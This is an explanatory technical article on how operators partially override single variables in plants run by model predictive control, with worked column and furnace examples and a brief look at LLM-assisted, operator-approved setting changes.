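# Operators overriding single variables while an optimizer keeps control of the rest of the plant

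## How a plant under a multivariable optimizer is run

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations run many of their units under an optimizer, software that adjusts flows, temperatures and pressures together about once a minute to move the unit towards the most profitable condition its limits allow. Operators can switch the optimizer off and run the unit by hand, or they can make a partial override, which restricts or replaces some of the optimizer's decisions while it goes on making the others. For example, an operator might tighten one limit, hold one valve where it is, or take one measurement out of the calculation. The effects are hard to predict from the overridden variable alone, because the optimizer recalculates all the others. Understanding them takes some knowledge of how the unit runs without intervention.

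### The layers of control

A process unit is a part of the plant with its own function, such as a distillation column. Several layers of control act on it at once, each slower than the one below. The bottom layer consists of base-layer loops, each of which controls a single measurement, such as a flow, by opening or closing a valve until the measurement matches its target value (the setpoint). Nearly all of these loops use PID control, a formula that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The layer above the loops is model predictive control (MPC), which predicts the plant's behavior with a model, plans moves within limits, applies the first move and then plans again. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), makes the same distinction, with the loops handling each variable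 individually and the layer above evaluating a set of variables and their joint effect on the unit.

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003), which draws mostly on information from vendors, describes a typical plant. The loops act every second, the MPC every minute, an economic optimizer for the unit every hour, and one for the whole plant every day.

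Each control layer usually acts by changing the setpoints of the layer below. An MPC that "moves the reflux" usually changes the setpoint of a flow controller, which moves the valve. For this to work, the lower layer has to finish responding before the upper one acts again. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) says the lower layer should be four to ten times faster than the upper one. A loop that responds as a first-order lag completes 98% of a setpoint change in four time constants, so the layer above can treat the change as done. At a ratio of three or less, the layers start to interact and control gets worse.

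In practice, according to Skogestad, industry usually has no separate optimization layer, so people optimize the economics by hand or engineers build the optimization into the control layer. Much of it ends up in the MPC. Almost all the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed contain a small steady-state optimizer, which recalculates the unit's best steady operating point within the current limits at every control cycle. This optimizer matters most for partial overrides because it reacts to an operator's change within a minute or so.

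The operator can intervene in any of these layers by typing a setpoint into a loop, changing a limit in the MPC, or disabling one of its variables.

Limits matter because the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet. Better control makes money because once a variable fluctuates less, its setpoint can move closer to the constraint without crossing it. Qin and Badgwell take this argument from the early French work on MPC. So the unit often sits at one of the MPC's limits, and an operator who pulls an active limit in by two degrees should expect the unit to move by about two degrees.

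### One column and the names of its variables

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises, liquid runs down, the lighter component leaves at the top (the overhead product) and the heavier one at the bottom. The main handles are the heat supplied at the base, the reflux (condensed overhead liquid that the plant sends back down the column) and the feed. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter of their textbook *Process Dynamics and Control*, reproduce the model of one such column with three inputs and four outputs. These are its steady gains, in the model's own units:

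| One unit more of | Overhead composition | Pressure drop | Lower temperature | Bottoms composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat input | 0.300 | 0.0072 | 3.90 | −1.57 |
| Reflux flow | −0.390 | 0.0024 | −4.35 | 1.37 |
| Feed flow | 0.100 | 0.0016 | −2.61 | 1.32 |

A table like this is called the gain matrix. It gives the steady-state change in each result per unit change in each handle. The signs make sense if the compositions are measured as impurity, because more heat drives heavy material into the overhead and purifies the bottoms, while more reflux does the reverse.

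The manipulated variables (MVs) are the quantities the controller may adjust, here heat, reflux and feed. The controlled variables (CVs) are the results it regulates, shown in the four columns of the table. A disturbance variable (DV) is a measured influence that the controller can use for prediction but cannot adjust. Feed is an MV here, but if the upstream unit sets the feed rate, the same row of the table describes a DV.

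A CV may have a target value that the controller tries to hold, or only an upper and a lower limit, which is called range control. Range control is the norm in many applications, according to Seborg and colleagues, who would keep targets for quantities such as pH or product quality. The choice affects the controller's degrees of freedom, which are the number of free MVs minus the number of CVs that it must hold at a value. A CV with only limits uses up a degree of freedom when it is at one of them, but not while it is between them.

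In an example that uses the gains above and invented aims, both compositions have targets, pressure drop and lower temperature have only limits, and profit grows with feed. Holding two CVs with three MVs leaves one degree of freedom, which the optimizer uses to raise feed. Solving the two composition columns of the table for constant compositions gives about 3.2 more units of heat and 2.7 more units of reflux for each extra unit of feed. Together, these three changes raise the pressure drop by about 0.03 and reduce the lower temperature by about 1.9. The optimizer therefore raises feed, heat and reflux together until the pressure drop or the lower temperature reaches its limit. No degree of freedom then remains, and the column is at its most profitable steady state.

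### One cycle of the controller

Qin and Badgwell's survey divides the calculation that an MPC repeats every minute into seven steps, and the textbook by Seborg and colleagues uses the same order. The survey describes the market in 1999, and products differ in the details, but the sequence is a good guide to where an operator's change enters the calculation.

At the start of each cycle, the controller reads the current value and status of every MV, CV and DV. A CV's status indicates whether its sensor works, and an MV's status indicates whether the loop below it is available. If that loop's valve is fully open, the controller can move the MV in only one direction.

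Next the controller corrects its predictions. For each CV, it subtracts the value its model predicted for this moment from the measured value and adds the difference, called the bias, to all future predictions. If the model predicted 80.0 degrees and the thermometer reads 81.5, for example, every later prediction goes up by 1.5. This amounts to assuming that a disturbance has just shifted the output and will stay constant. The bias does not identify the cause of the error, such as a richer feed, a drifting sensor or a bypass valve that someone opened by hand.

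The third step determines which variables the controller will use, and this is where the software detects a partial override. A CV is included if its measurement is good and the operator has enabled it. An MV must meet the same two conditions, and the loop beneath it must also accept setpoints from the controller. If the loop does not accept them, the controller keeps measuring the MV and treats it as a DV. It still predicts the MV's effects on the CVs but cannot adjust it. Two of the leading products of the time, DMC-plus and RMPCT, shut down immediately if a CV that the engineers had marked as critical failed. If a noncritical CV failed, they continued with the model's prediction in place of the measurement.

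The set of variables can change from one minute to the next, so the controller then checks whether the remaining MVs can still move the remaining CVs independently. If they can do so only with very large moves, a state called ill-conditioning, the controller removes the ill-conditioning.

Then the steady-state optimizer finds the resting point. Leaving out optional terms that pull the unit towards reference values, the problem in Seborg and colleagues has this form:

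$$\min_{u,\,y,\,s}\; c^{\top}u+d^{\top}y+s^{\top}Ws$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \Delta y=K\,\Delta u+b,\qquad u^{-}\le u\le u^{+},\qquad y^{-}-s\le y\le y^{+}+s$$

Here $u$ and $y$ are the steady-state values of the MVs and CVs, $c$ and $d$ are their costs (negative for whatever earns money), $K$ is the gain matrix, and $b$ is the bias from the second step. To maximize the flow of the first MV, an engineer sets its cost to −1 and all the other costs to zero. The slack $s$ is how far a CV lies outside its limits, and $W$ sets the penalty for that violation.

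The problem has slack in its CV limits but none in its MV limits. All the surveyed products enforced MV limits as hard constraints in this step, while several softened the CV limits, because a large disturbance can make it impossible to respect every one of them. The controller therefore will not plan to cross a limit that an operator sets on an MV, but it can often cross one set on a CV at a penalty. Even a hard CV limit applies to the predicted value, so the real value can cross it if the model is poor. The limits $u^{-}$, $u^{+}$, $y^{-}$ and $y^{+}$ are plain numbers that the software reads anew at each cycle, which is why, as Seborg and colleagues remark, new limits are easy to accommodate. Nobody has to retune or rebuild anything, and the next resting point is the best one within the new limits.

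Once the resting point is set, the dynamic optimization chooses a sequence of MV moves to reach it over a control horizon of $M$ steps, and evaluates the predicted CVs over a longer prediction horizon of $P$ steps. It minimizes the sum of four terms, which are the distance of the CVs from their desired path, violations of CV limits, the distance of the MVs from their resting values, and the size of the moves. The penalty on move size determines how gently or briskly the MPC acts, and it explains why a plant may take many cycles to finish responding after an operator changes a limit.

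Finally, the controller sends the first move of the plan, usually as setpoints for the base-layer loops, and discards the rest. A minute later it starts over with new measurements and possibly new limits.

### Fat, square and thin plants

The third step of the cycle can change what the unit is able to do. Qin and Badgwell classify plants by the shape of the gain matrix. A fat plant has more MVs than CVs, and the optimizer can use the spare MVs to increase profit. A square plant has equal numbers of each and a unique solution, so there is nothing left to optimize. A thin plant has more CVs than MVs, and the controller cannot meet all its objectives. Fat plants are the common case and square ones are rare, but a plant's shape can change during operation. A saturated valve, a failed signal or an operator's intervention removes an MV, which may return at any later cycle.

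In the illustration's column, suppose that an operator holds the reflux at a fixed value before the pressure drop or the lower temperature has reached a limit. The plant goes from fat to square, because only heat and feed rate remain to hold the two compositions. The optimizer can no longer raise the feed rate for profit, since any increase would push at least one composition off its target. If the feed becomes richer in the heavy component, the controller can hold both compositions only by changing heat and feed rate together, so the production rate moves whenever purity needs correcting. An operator who fixed the reflux to steady the column may well be puzzled when the throughput varies. If the pressure drop then reaches its upper limit as well, the plant becomes thin, and the controller cannot hold all three CVs with the two remaining MVs.

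When the optimizer cannot keep every CV within its limits, which limits it violates depends on choices engineers made earlier. Some controllers spread the violation over all the CVs in a least-squares sense. Others rank the CVs, and DMC-plus never sacrifices a higher-ranked CV to improve a lower-ranked one. The need to choose comes from the plant and would arise under any controller. *Optimal Operation with Changing Active Constraint Regions using Classical Advanced Control* (Reyes-Lúa, Zotică and Skogestad, 2018) simulates a cooler with two MVs, the flow of cooling water and the flow of the hot stream, run by ordinary PID controllers with some switching logic and no MPC. The outlet temperature of the hot stream was ranked above its throughput. When the cooling water arrived 2 °C warmer and later another 4 °C warmer, its valve opened fully. The only way to hold the temperature was then to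 cut the hot flow, so the controllers reduced throughput, which ranked lower.

For a column with three MVs, an operator can do this arithmetic mentally. The largest application in the survey, on an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Most of those outputs presumably had ranges rather than targets, since the controller could not have met targets for all of them. The number of degrees of freedom left then depends on which ranges are active in a given minute, and only the software can keep track of it.

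### Learned policies

An alternative to MPC, still mostly a research subject in the process industries, is the learned policy: a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to actions. In reinforcement learning, the function improves by trial and error on the plant or, often, on a simulation of it. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) notes that model-free reinforcement learning can need prohibitive amounts of data at industrial scale. For an operator's override, the most important difference between MPC and a learned policy is when the optimization happens. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that an MPC solves its optimization problem online at every step, while a learned policy is an explicit function of the state whose parameters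 were adjusted in training. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) likewise describes learning a policy as moving most of the computation offline, which makes the policy very quick to evaluate. Write $x$ for the state of the plant and $\ell$ for the limits in force. The MPC computes each move from both $x$ and $\ell$. The trained policy computes $\pi_\theta(x)$, where the parameters $\theta$ are fixed, and does not depend on $\ell$ unless the designers made the limits an input and varied them during training. So when an operator tightens a limit, the next MPC move takes it into account, but a policy trained without that input gives the same output as before for the same state.

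## The kinds of partial override

An operator who wants to take back part of a unit can either change the data the MPC uses or bypass the MPC and change the plant. Drawing on his work as a consultant on these controllers, Boder writes in *Switching off* that operators learn at the control panel how to change limits and drop non-critical variables. They can also adjust the loops and equipment beneath the MPC. These actions can look alike from the control room because most of them leave some quantity at the value the operator chose, but the optimizer responds to them differently.

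### What the operator changes

Clamping an MV means narrowing its limits $u^{-}$ and $u^{+}$ until the controller has little room between them. Suppose the heat to a column is at 95 units, with limits of 60 and 100, and an operator narrows the limits to 78 and 82. A limit on how fast the heat may change can delay its arrival in the new range. In the Norwegian oil company Statoil's own software, limits on how fast an MV may move take priority over its high and low limits (Strand, 2012, *MPC in Statoil*).

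Clamping a CV means narrowing the range between $y^{-}$ and $y^{+}$, which is usually a weaker instruction than clamping an MV because CV limits are often soft. Strand ranks these soft limits below every MV limit and marks hard CV limits as practically never used. Some products show the operator when the controller has dropped a limit. Composite, an option in DMC-plus, computes one resting point for several controllers together and reports a code for each CV. *Puesta en marcha de herramienta de control DMC*, a degree project from Seville by Cuadrado Alvarado, reproduces the vendor's list of codes. A CV whose planned resting point is at its upper limit gets a different code from one whose upper limit Composite had to drop to find any solution.

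Freezing an MV means holding it at a single value. The operator can do this by setting its high and low limits equal, by dropping it from the controller, or by putting its loop in manual, with slightly different results. If the limits on reflux are equal, the MPC keeps sending the same setpoint and the flow loop keeps the flow constant. In manual, the valve opening stays constant, so the flow changes whenever the pressure across the valve changes.

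Equal limits freeze an MV, but on a CV they are the extreme case of a clamp, turning a range into a target. Composite's code for a CV with equal limits is "setpoint". The CV then always uses up a degree of freedom. In the illustration's column, where two compositions already have targets, an operator who sets equal limits on the pressure drop uses up the last degree of freedom, and the optimizer can no longer raise the feed for profit.

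Dropping a variable means taking it out of the controller's problem. Dropping an MV gives the optimizer one less variable to adjust, while dropping a CV gives it one less requirement to meet, and so more freedom. Dropping a CV therefore fits the definition of a partial override rather badly, but it belongs here because the operator takes over responsibility for keeping that variable in bounds. Software also drops CVs automatically. Qin and Badgwell report that RMPCT drops a failed non-critical CV after a set period, and that controllers typically disable a CV whose analyser has gone too many cycles without a new reading.

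Adding a constraint means giving the optimizer a limit on a quantity that had none. If engineers have already included the quantity as a CV but it is switched off, the operator only has to enable it. For a new quantity, the controller needs a model of how each MV affects it. Engineers get such models by stepping each MV 8 to 15 times while the plant runs, and according to Qin and Badgwell a full plant test can take 5 to 15 days. An operator cannot do that during a shift. Boder lists a missing key constraint among the main reasons operators switch a controller off. An operator who leaves the controller on can only approximate the constraint by clamping a variable that the controller already has.

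The operator can also put a base-layer loop in manual and set the valve directly, in which case the loop no longer follows setpoints from above. In Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014), an example built on a simulated chemical plant, the MPC writes the setpoints of five controllers, three for feed flows and two for reactor temperature and pressure. If the operator puts any of these in manual, the MPC can no longer act on the plant through that controller.

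Finally, people can change equipment that the controller does not model, for example by opening a bypass, starting a second pump or taking a heat exchanger out for cleaning.

| Action | Does the optimizer have the change in its data? | Can it predict the effect? | What does the action express? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp an MV | Yes | Yes | Usually blocks one means |
| Clamp a CV | Yes | Yes | Usually states the aim |
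| Freeze an MV by equal limits | Yes | Yes | Usually blocks one means |
| Drop an MV | Yes | Yes, while its measurement is good | Blocks one means |
| Drop a CV | Yes | Often, but it no longer acts on the prediction | Withdraws an aim |
| Add a constraint | Yes | Only with a model for it | Usually states the aim |
| Put a loop in manual | Only if a status signal reports it | Only if a status signal reports it | Blocks one means |
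| Change unmodelled equipment | No | No, it can only correct afterwards | Depends on the purpose |

### Known and unknown overrides

An override is known if it reaches the optimizer as a changed limit or status, and unknown if it does not. To see what this does to the calculation, split the steady-state prediction into the MVs that the optimizer still controls, $u_f$, and the one that the operator has taken, $u_j$:

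$$\Delta y = K_f\,\Delta u_f + k_j\,\Delta u_j + b$$

Here $k_j$ holds the gains of the overridden MV. If the override is known, the software uses the measured change in $u_j$. If it is unknown, the software uses the planned change, and the prediction is off by $k_j$ times the difference between the planned and actual changes.

In the column example, the reflux loop could be in manual without the MPC receiving any signal of this. If the MPC then increases its reflux target by two units, it predicts from the gains in the column's model that the overhead composition will fall by 0.78 and the bottoms composition will rise by 2.74. Neither composition changes. The controller therefore adds 0.78 to its overhead prediction and subtracts 2.74 from its bottoms prediction, as it would after a real disturbance of that size, and calculates its next moves from the corrected predictions.

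Whether this happens depends on signals that engineers set up long before. DMC-plus reads a code for each MV that shows whether it can move in both directions, in one, or not at all. The code is meant to prevent windup, in which a controller's internal state keeps growing while its output has no effect on the plant. If a plant cannot supply the code, the instructions that Cuadrado Alvarado reproduces tell engineers to set it to zero, the default value, which means the MV can move freely in both directions, and to warn operators that the protection is missing. As a workaround, engineers can include the loop's output as an extra CV, and Qin and Badgwell describe valve positions as typical additions of this kind. If the MPC then predicts that a valve will move but it doesn't, the broken link at least shows up as a prediction error on that valve.

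The link can also break further down. In the Siemens example, the MPC sends a setpoint to the reactor temperature controller, which sends its own setpoint to a cooling-water controller, which moves the valve. If an operator puts the cooling-water controller in manual, the MPC can no longer adjust reactor temperature through that setpoint, even though the temperature controller may still accept it. The MPC can detect the override only if the signals between the controllers carry the status all the way up.

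A field operator who opens a bypass by hand without telling the control room creates an unknown override. The panel operator is unaware of it, and the MPC does not account for it. A phone call would inform the panel operator, but the MPC has no input for the open bypass, so the panel operator would have to turn it into a known override, perhaps by dropping the affected CV until someone closes the bypass. Without the call, the override shows up mainly in the prediction errors. DMC-plus adds these up for each CV, and according to its documentation a change in the total indicates either a wrong model or an unmeasured disturbance. The total is useful as an alarm but, like the bias, does not identify the cause.

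The bias correction only partly handles such a change, because it shifts the predictions but leaves the gains unchanged. Suppose a model predicts that one unit of cooling water lowers a temperature by 2 degrees, but with the bypass open the actual drop is 1 degree. Each minute the controller corrects its prediction to match the measured temperature, but each new move still has half the planned effect. Qin and Badgwell add that this form of correction makes an MPC slow to reject disturbances that enter at the process input.

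### Stating an aim or blocking a means

An operator may clamp a variable because it matters itself or because it affects something else that does. Suppose the operator of the column is worried about flooding, which shows up as a high pressure drop. An upper limit on the pressure drop addresses this concern directly. An upper limit on heat blocks only one way of raising the pressure drop, because according to the column's gains, more reflux or more feed also raises it. If the composition limits leave room, the optimizer can still move the column towards flooding.

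The same clamp on heat would match the operator's aim exactly if the problem were in the heater itself, such as a fouled tube that the operator wants to protect. Whether a clamp matches the aim therefore depends on the operator's reason, which the software does not record, so the last column of the table can only give the usual case. An operator can also specify the wrong aim. Clamping a tray temperature to protect purity limits a proxy, and purity can still change at a constant temperature if the feed composition or the pressure changes.

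### Actions that are not partial overrides

In a full takeover, the optimizer decides nothing. Alibaba Cloud's *DT-MPC v3.1*, the documentation of a commercial controller, describes a main switch that stops the MPC from modifying its MVs. Boder finds that operators with a problem tend to switch off the entire controller, and do not always isolate the fault and keep the rest running. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, warn that an operator may do so whenever the control actions are hard to understand, and may leave the MPC off for the rest of the shift. The line between partial override and full takeover is not sharp, because operators can clamp so many variables that a controller is still switched on but has nothing left to decide.

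A partial override can also become a full one without the operator choosing it. DMC-plus requires any ramping CV, such as a tank level, to come to rest at steady state. If it cannot find such a solution, it shuts off with a warning. Qin and Badgwell say that a large disturbance is the likely cause and that widening the MV limits is one possible remedy, which suggests that an operator who has narrowed those limits makes a shutdown more likely.

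Changing the objective changes which point the optimizer selects within the limits, but not the limits themselves. In Composite, each MV's cost is entered separately from its limits, and engineers can also choose to have the optimizer move that MV as little as possible. Statoil's software also accepts an "ideal value" for an MV, which the controller moves toward at a chosen priority. If an operator enters 80 as the ideal value for heat, the controller may still set heat to 95 to meet a higher-priority goal. The distinction between limits and objective is clearer for MVs than for CVs, because a soft CV limit is itself a penalty in the objective. A fair rule is to go by what the operator edited, so that a new $y^{+}$ is an override and a new cost or penalty weight is a change of objective.

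An automatic safety trip acts without an operator and does not depend on the optimizer. Siemens puts the safety interlocks of its example plant in the basic automation, which has to work whether or not the MPC is running. The plant's reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it warms, so a late response could let it run away. A trip may look much like an operator's manual intervention to the optimizer, since in both cases a valve stops following commands. Smith (2010), in *Advanced Process Control*, uses "override control" differently, for an automatic scheme that enforces limits, such as a limit on the temperature of returning cooling water.

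Correcting a measurement is harder to place. If a laboratory sample shows that an analyser reads 0.2 too low, an operator who adds 0.2 is repairing the data and overriding nothing. Now suppose the analyser is right, and the operator adds an amount $\delta$ because the controller will not move far enough without it. The controller then enforces

$$y^{-}\le y+\delta\le y^{+}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y^{-}-\delta\le y\le y^{+}-\delta$$

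This has the same effect as moving both limits down by $\delta$, so it is a partial override. But it is hidden, because the software treats it as information about the plant and the screen still shows the old limits. The controller is unlikely to detect it. Qin and Badgwell found that most products detected only complete sensor failures, where readings fell outside preset limits, and generally missed a bias within the normal range.

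### Overrides in ordinary language

Pershing, Stone and colleagues, in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC* (2026), let an operator type a request that a large language model (LLM) translates into new settings for an MPC. The LLM, gemma3:12b, ran on a graphics card in the laboratory. Its prompt listed the settings it could change and their effects. A program extracted the proposed changes from its answer, and they reached the controller only if the operator approved them.

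The hardware was a small teaching device with two heaters and two temperature sensors, connected to a computer by USB. The MPC planned in steps of five seconds. The group tried four kinds of request:

| Request | What the LLM changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make temperature 1 faster and temperature 2 slower | Response time constants, from 30 s to 5 s and 60 s | Temperature 1 overshot by about 3 °C; temperature 2 rose more smoothly |
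| Prevent overshoot | Both time constants, from 30 s to 60 s, plus some redundant settings | No overshoot, slower rise |
| Smooth out heater 2 | Penalty on its moves, from 0 to 10 and then 20 | Smoother heater; nearly 400 s to reach 40 °C |
| Keep temperature 1 at 38–42 °C and heater 1 at 20–70% | Limits on the temperature and the heater | Heater stayed in range; temperature briefly exceeded 42 °C |

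By the definitions above, only the last request was a partial override, which clamped an MV and a CV. The others retuned the controller. The overshoot in the last test reflects the usual difference between hard MV limits and soft CV limits. The operator's wording hid this difference by asking to "keep" both quantities within bounds, when the MV bound was a firm limit and the CV bound only a preference. Pershing and colleagues acknowledge that strict temperature limits would need further methods.

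This is thin evidence about plants. The paper reports no success rate over repeated requests, and the group issued each command at the start of a new run, so the tests don't show much about an operator stepping in during steady operation. An optimizer with two heaters also has few ways to respond. The redundant settings in the second test may be the more interesting result, because an operator who approves a list of parameter changes has to judge whether each one serves the request.

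Other groups restrict the language model further or give it a different job. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), the LLM may edit only a preset group of the MPC's parameters, and a gate limits the size and speed of each change before it takes effect. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), an LLM turns a user's instructions into, among other things, the set of states that the controller treats as safe. This adds or moves a constraint on a slower cycle than the control itself. *InstructMPC* (Wu, Ai and Li, 2025) uses an LLM to turn instructions into predictions for the MPC. A person who tells such a controller about a coming event gives it information, like the operator who repairs a reading, without restricting what it can do.

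*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which an LLM reads or changes values on a machine through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment. The system's developers later transferred it to a spray-coating machine in actual use. The system has no optimizer, but if a plant used the same method to write to a loop beneath an MPC, the MPC would have no record of the override unless the loop reported it, however clearly the operator had phrased the request.

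## How the controller moves its other variables when one is fixed

When an operator changes one MV and holds it there, the controller normally compensates by moving the remaining MVs to cancel the effect on its CVs. It uses the same calculation to correct for a colder feed or a sticking valve, so nobody has to program compensation specifically for overrides. The controller compensates at once if it receives the overridden value, and otherwise over several cycles, as the effects show up in the measurements.

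The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two burners heat a stream of oil that flows through tubes in a furnace. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the fuel to the burners, $T$ the temperature of the stream as it leaves, and $S$ the metal temperature of one tube, all as changes from the starting point:

$$T = 2u_1 + u_2 \qquad\qquad S = u_1 + 1.5\,u_2$$

The controller holds $T$ at a target by adjusting the two burners. The engineers have set it to use burner 2 first and burner 1 only when necessary. The operator's screen shows $S$, but the controller does not use it. Qin and Badgwell describe a similar arrangement on a real furnace, where an early MPC at Shell Oil adjusted the fuel gas pressure in three burners to control a stream's temperature at three points.

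The operator notices that the tube is too hot and cuts burner 1 by 5 units. If nothing else moved, the tube would cool by 5 degrees and the stream by 10.

### Compensation for a known override

If the loop beneath burner 1 reports that it no longer accepts setpoints, the controller treats the burner as a DV. It reads the new fuel flow, predicts that $T$ will fall by 10, and looks for moves of the remaining MVs that prevent this. In the notation of the previous section, for CVs with targets that already sit on them, the free MVs must satisfy

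$$K_f\,\Delta u_f = -\,k_j\,\Delta u_j$$

Here that gives $u_2 = -2 \times (-5) = 10$. The controller plans the whole increase in the first cycle after the cut, before the stream has started to cool. Setting both limits on burner 1 to the lower value would give the same answer, because the optimizer would then have to find its resting point with $u_1 = -5$.

The accuracy of this early correction depends on the model. Suppose burner 1 actually warms the stream by 1.5 degrees per unit, but the model's value is 2. The cut then lowers $T$ by 7.5 degrees, the controller still adds 10 units at burner 2, and the stream ends up 2.5 degrees too warm. Over the next cycles, feedback removes this error by reducing the increase at burner 2 to 7.5 units. The plant's final state therefore depends partly on this slower correction from measurements, even when the override is known.

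If the operator freezes a manipulated variable (MV) at its current value, the controller has nothing to compensate for at first. It starts compensating with the other MVs when something else changes, such as the feed temperature, because it has to handle that change without the frozen one. An operator may therefore freeze a valve, see no reaction for an hour and reasonably conclude that the rest of the unit is unaffected.

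### Compensation for an unknown override

Now suppose the controller gets no signal that the operator has cut burner 1, perhaps because a field operator throttled a hand valve in the fuel line. The model still has the burner at its old value and predicts no change in $T$. The bias correction described earlier now does all the work. In Qin and Badgwell's notation, it looks like this at cycle $k$:

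$$b_k = y_k^{m} - y_k \qquad\qquad y_{k+j} = g(x_{k+j},u_{k+j}) + b_k$$

Here $b_k$ is the bias, $y_k^m$ the measurement, $y_k$ the prediction for the same moment, and $g$ the model's output equation. Qin and Badgwell note that for stable processes, treating the bias as a lasting disturbance gives the controller integral action, so it keeps correcting until no steady error remains. This is why an unknown override leads to the same steady state as a known one, as long as the remaining MVs have room to move.

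Getting there takes longer. Suppose both temperatures close half of the remaining gap to a new steady value each minute, the operator makes the cut just before the cycle at minute 0, and the controller moves burner 2 straight to each newly calculated resting value. At minute 1 the stream has cooled by 5 degrees, so the bias is −5 and burner 2 goes up to 5. At minute 2 the measured stream is still 5 degrees low, but the model predicted a rise of 2.5 from burner 2, so the bias is −7.5 and burner 2 goes up to 7.5.

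| Minute | Burner 2, known | Stream, known | Tube, known | Burner 2, unknown | Stream, unknown | Tube, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +10 | 0 | +5.0 | +5.0 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | +10 | 0 | +7.5 | +7.5 | −5.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +10 | 0 | +8.8 | +8.8 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| 4 | +10 | 0 | +9.4 | +9.4 | −2.5 | +5.6 |
| 6 | +10 | 0 | +9.8 | +9.8 | −0.9 | +8.4 |
| At rest | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 |

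In both cases the operator cuts a burner to cool the tube by 5 degrees, and the tube ends up 10 degrees hotter. The unknown override is arguably more misleading, because the tube cools for the first minute and the cut appears to be working. The operator may have turned to another screen by the time the temperature passes its starting value. A real controller would take longer in both cases, because it penalizes large moves.

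A CV measured by an analyser may have no new reading in most cycles, and the controllers that Qin and Badgwell surveyed typically skip the bias update until one arrives, which delays compensation for an unknown override. If the sensor of a non-critical CV fails, DMC-plus and RMPCT can run on the model's prediction instead, but the bias is then zero, so the controller cannot compensate for an unknown override's effect on that CV. It can still compensate for a known override, because the model predicts its effect.

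The correction is slow because a cut in fuel changes the plant's input and affects the temperature gradually, while the bias treats the whole error as arising at the output. Qin and Badgwell cite work by Muske and Rawlings showing that a model of input disturbances can address this directly. With such a model, the controller could estimate that less heat is entering than planned and predict the rest of the fall in temperature, so it would cancel an operator's unreported cut sooner. The natural way to include such a model is with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a process's internal state from its measurements, but only two of the surveyed products used one.

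### When compensation reverses the operator's change

In the furnace, compensation more than cancels the effect on the tube, and the gains show why. Burner 1 adds half a degree to the tube for each degree it adds to the stream. Burner 2 adds a degree and a half. When the controller holds the stream's temperature constant, it replaces heat from burner 1 with heat from burner 2, which is three times as hard on the tube. With $T$ held, the effect of burner 1 on the tube is

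$$\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta u_1} = 1 - 1.5\times\frac{2}{1} = -2$$

where it was +1 with burner 2 fixed. Control engineers divide the effect with burner 2 fixed by the effect with $T$ held and call the result the relative gain. Here it is 1/(−2) = −0.5, and a negative value means that an adjustment changes direction once the rest of the system is under control. If burner 2 heated the tube by only 0.3 degrees per unit, the compensating 10 units would add 3 degrees, and the tube would end up 2 degrees cooler. The operator would get 40% of the intended cooling.

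The reversal also occurs with the published gains of the distillation column from the first section, if both compositions have targets. Suppose an operator cuts the heat by one unit to bring down the lower temperature. From the gain table alone, the temperature should fall by 3.9. But to keep both compositions on target, the controller has to cut the reflux by about 0.85 and the feed by about 0.31. Less reflux raises the lower temperature by 3.7 and less feed raises it by 0.8, so the temperature ends up about 0.6 higher than before the operator cut the heat.

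The same cut in heat would by itself lower the pressure drop by 0.0072, and the controller's reductions in reflux and feed bring the total to almost 0.01. An operator worried about flooding would therefore get more relief than expected, though one who wanted a cooler column would be disappointed. Both results are approximate. The 0.6 rise in the lower temperature is a small difference between large numbers, and an error of about a sixth in the reflux gain on that temperature would be enough to eliminate it.

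The controller cannot compensate if the operator's change has used up the last degree of freedom, because no MV is free to move, and the CV shifts. If $T$ has a range instead of a target, the controller can let it drift before responding. With a range that lets the stream fall by 4 degrees, burner 2 only needs to rise by 6, and the tube ends up 4 degrees hotter instead of 10. The tube would end up cooler than it started only if the range allowed a fall of more than 6.7 degrees. If the remaining MVs have only a weak effect on the CV, the compensating moves become very large, which is the problem of ill-conditioning.

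### Stating the wanted result as a limit

The operator's purpose was a cooler tube, and the controller had no data on the tube. Suppose engineers add $S$ as a CV with a high limit of 0, meaning no hotter than before the cut, and rank it above $T$. With burner 1 at −5 and known to be there, the limit requires

$$-5 + 1.5\,u_2 \le 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_2 \le 3.3$$

The controller raises burner 2 by 3.3 and stops. The stream settles 6.7 degrees below its target, because $-10 + 3.3 = -6.7$.

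The tube is then at its limit, as hot as it was before the operator acted. A limit of 0 keeps the tube from getting hotter but doesn't cool it, because the controller raises burner 2 as far as the limit allows to bring the stream closer to its target. To make the tube 5 degrees cooler, the operator has to set the limit at −5. Burner 2 then cannot rise at all, and the stream cools by the full 10 degrees.

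With a limit on $S$, the operator may not need to touch the burners. If both are free and the limit is −5, the two equations have a solution that keeps the stream on target:

$$u_1 = +2.5,\quad u_2 = -5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 5 - 5 = 0,\quad S = 2.5 - 7.5 = -5$$

The controller cools the tube by cutting burner 2 and *raising* burner 1, so the operator had cut the wrong one. It would have been a natural mistake, since burner 1 has the larger effect on the stream and no screen showed the gains for the tube. Whether the controller's solution is better than the operator's depends on whether the model of $S$ is about right and whether the tube is the only concern. If burner 1 had a damaged tip, for example, the operator would still have good reason to keep it low.

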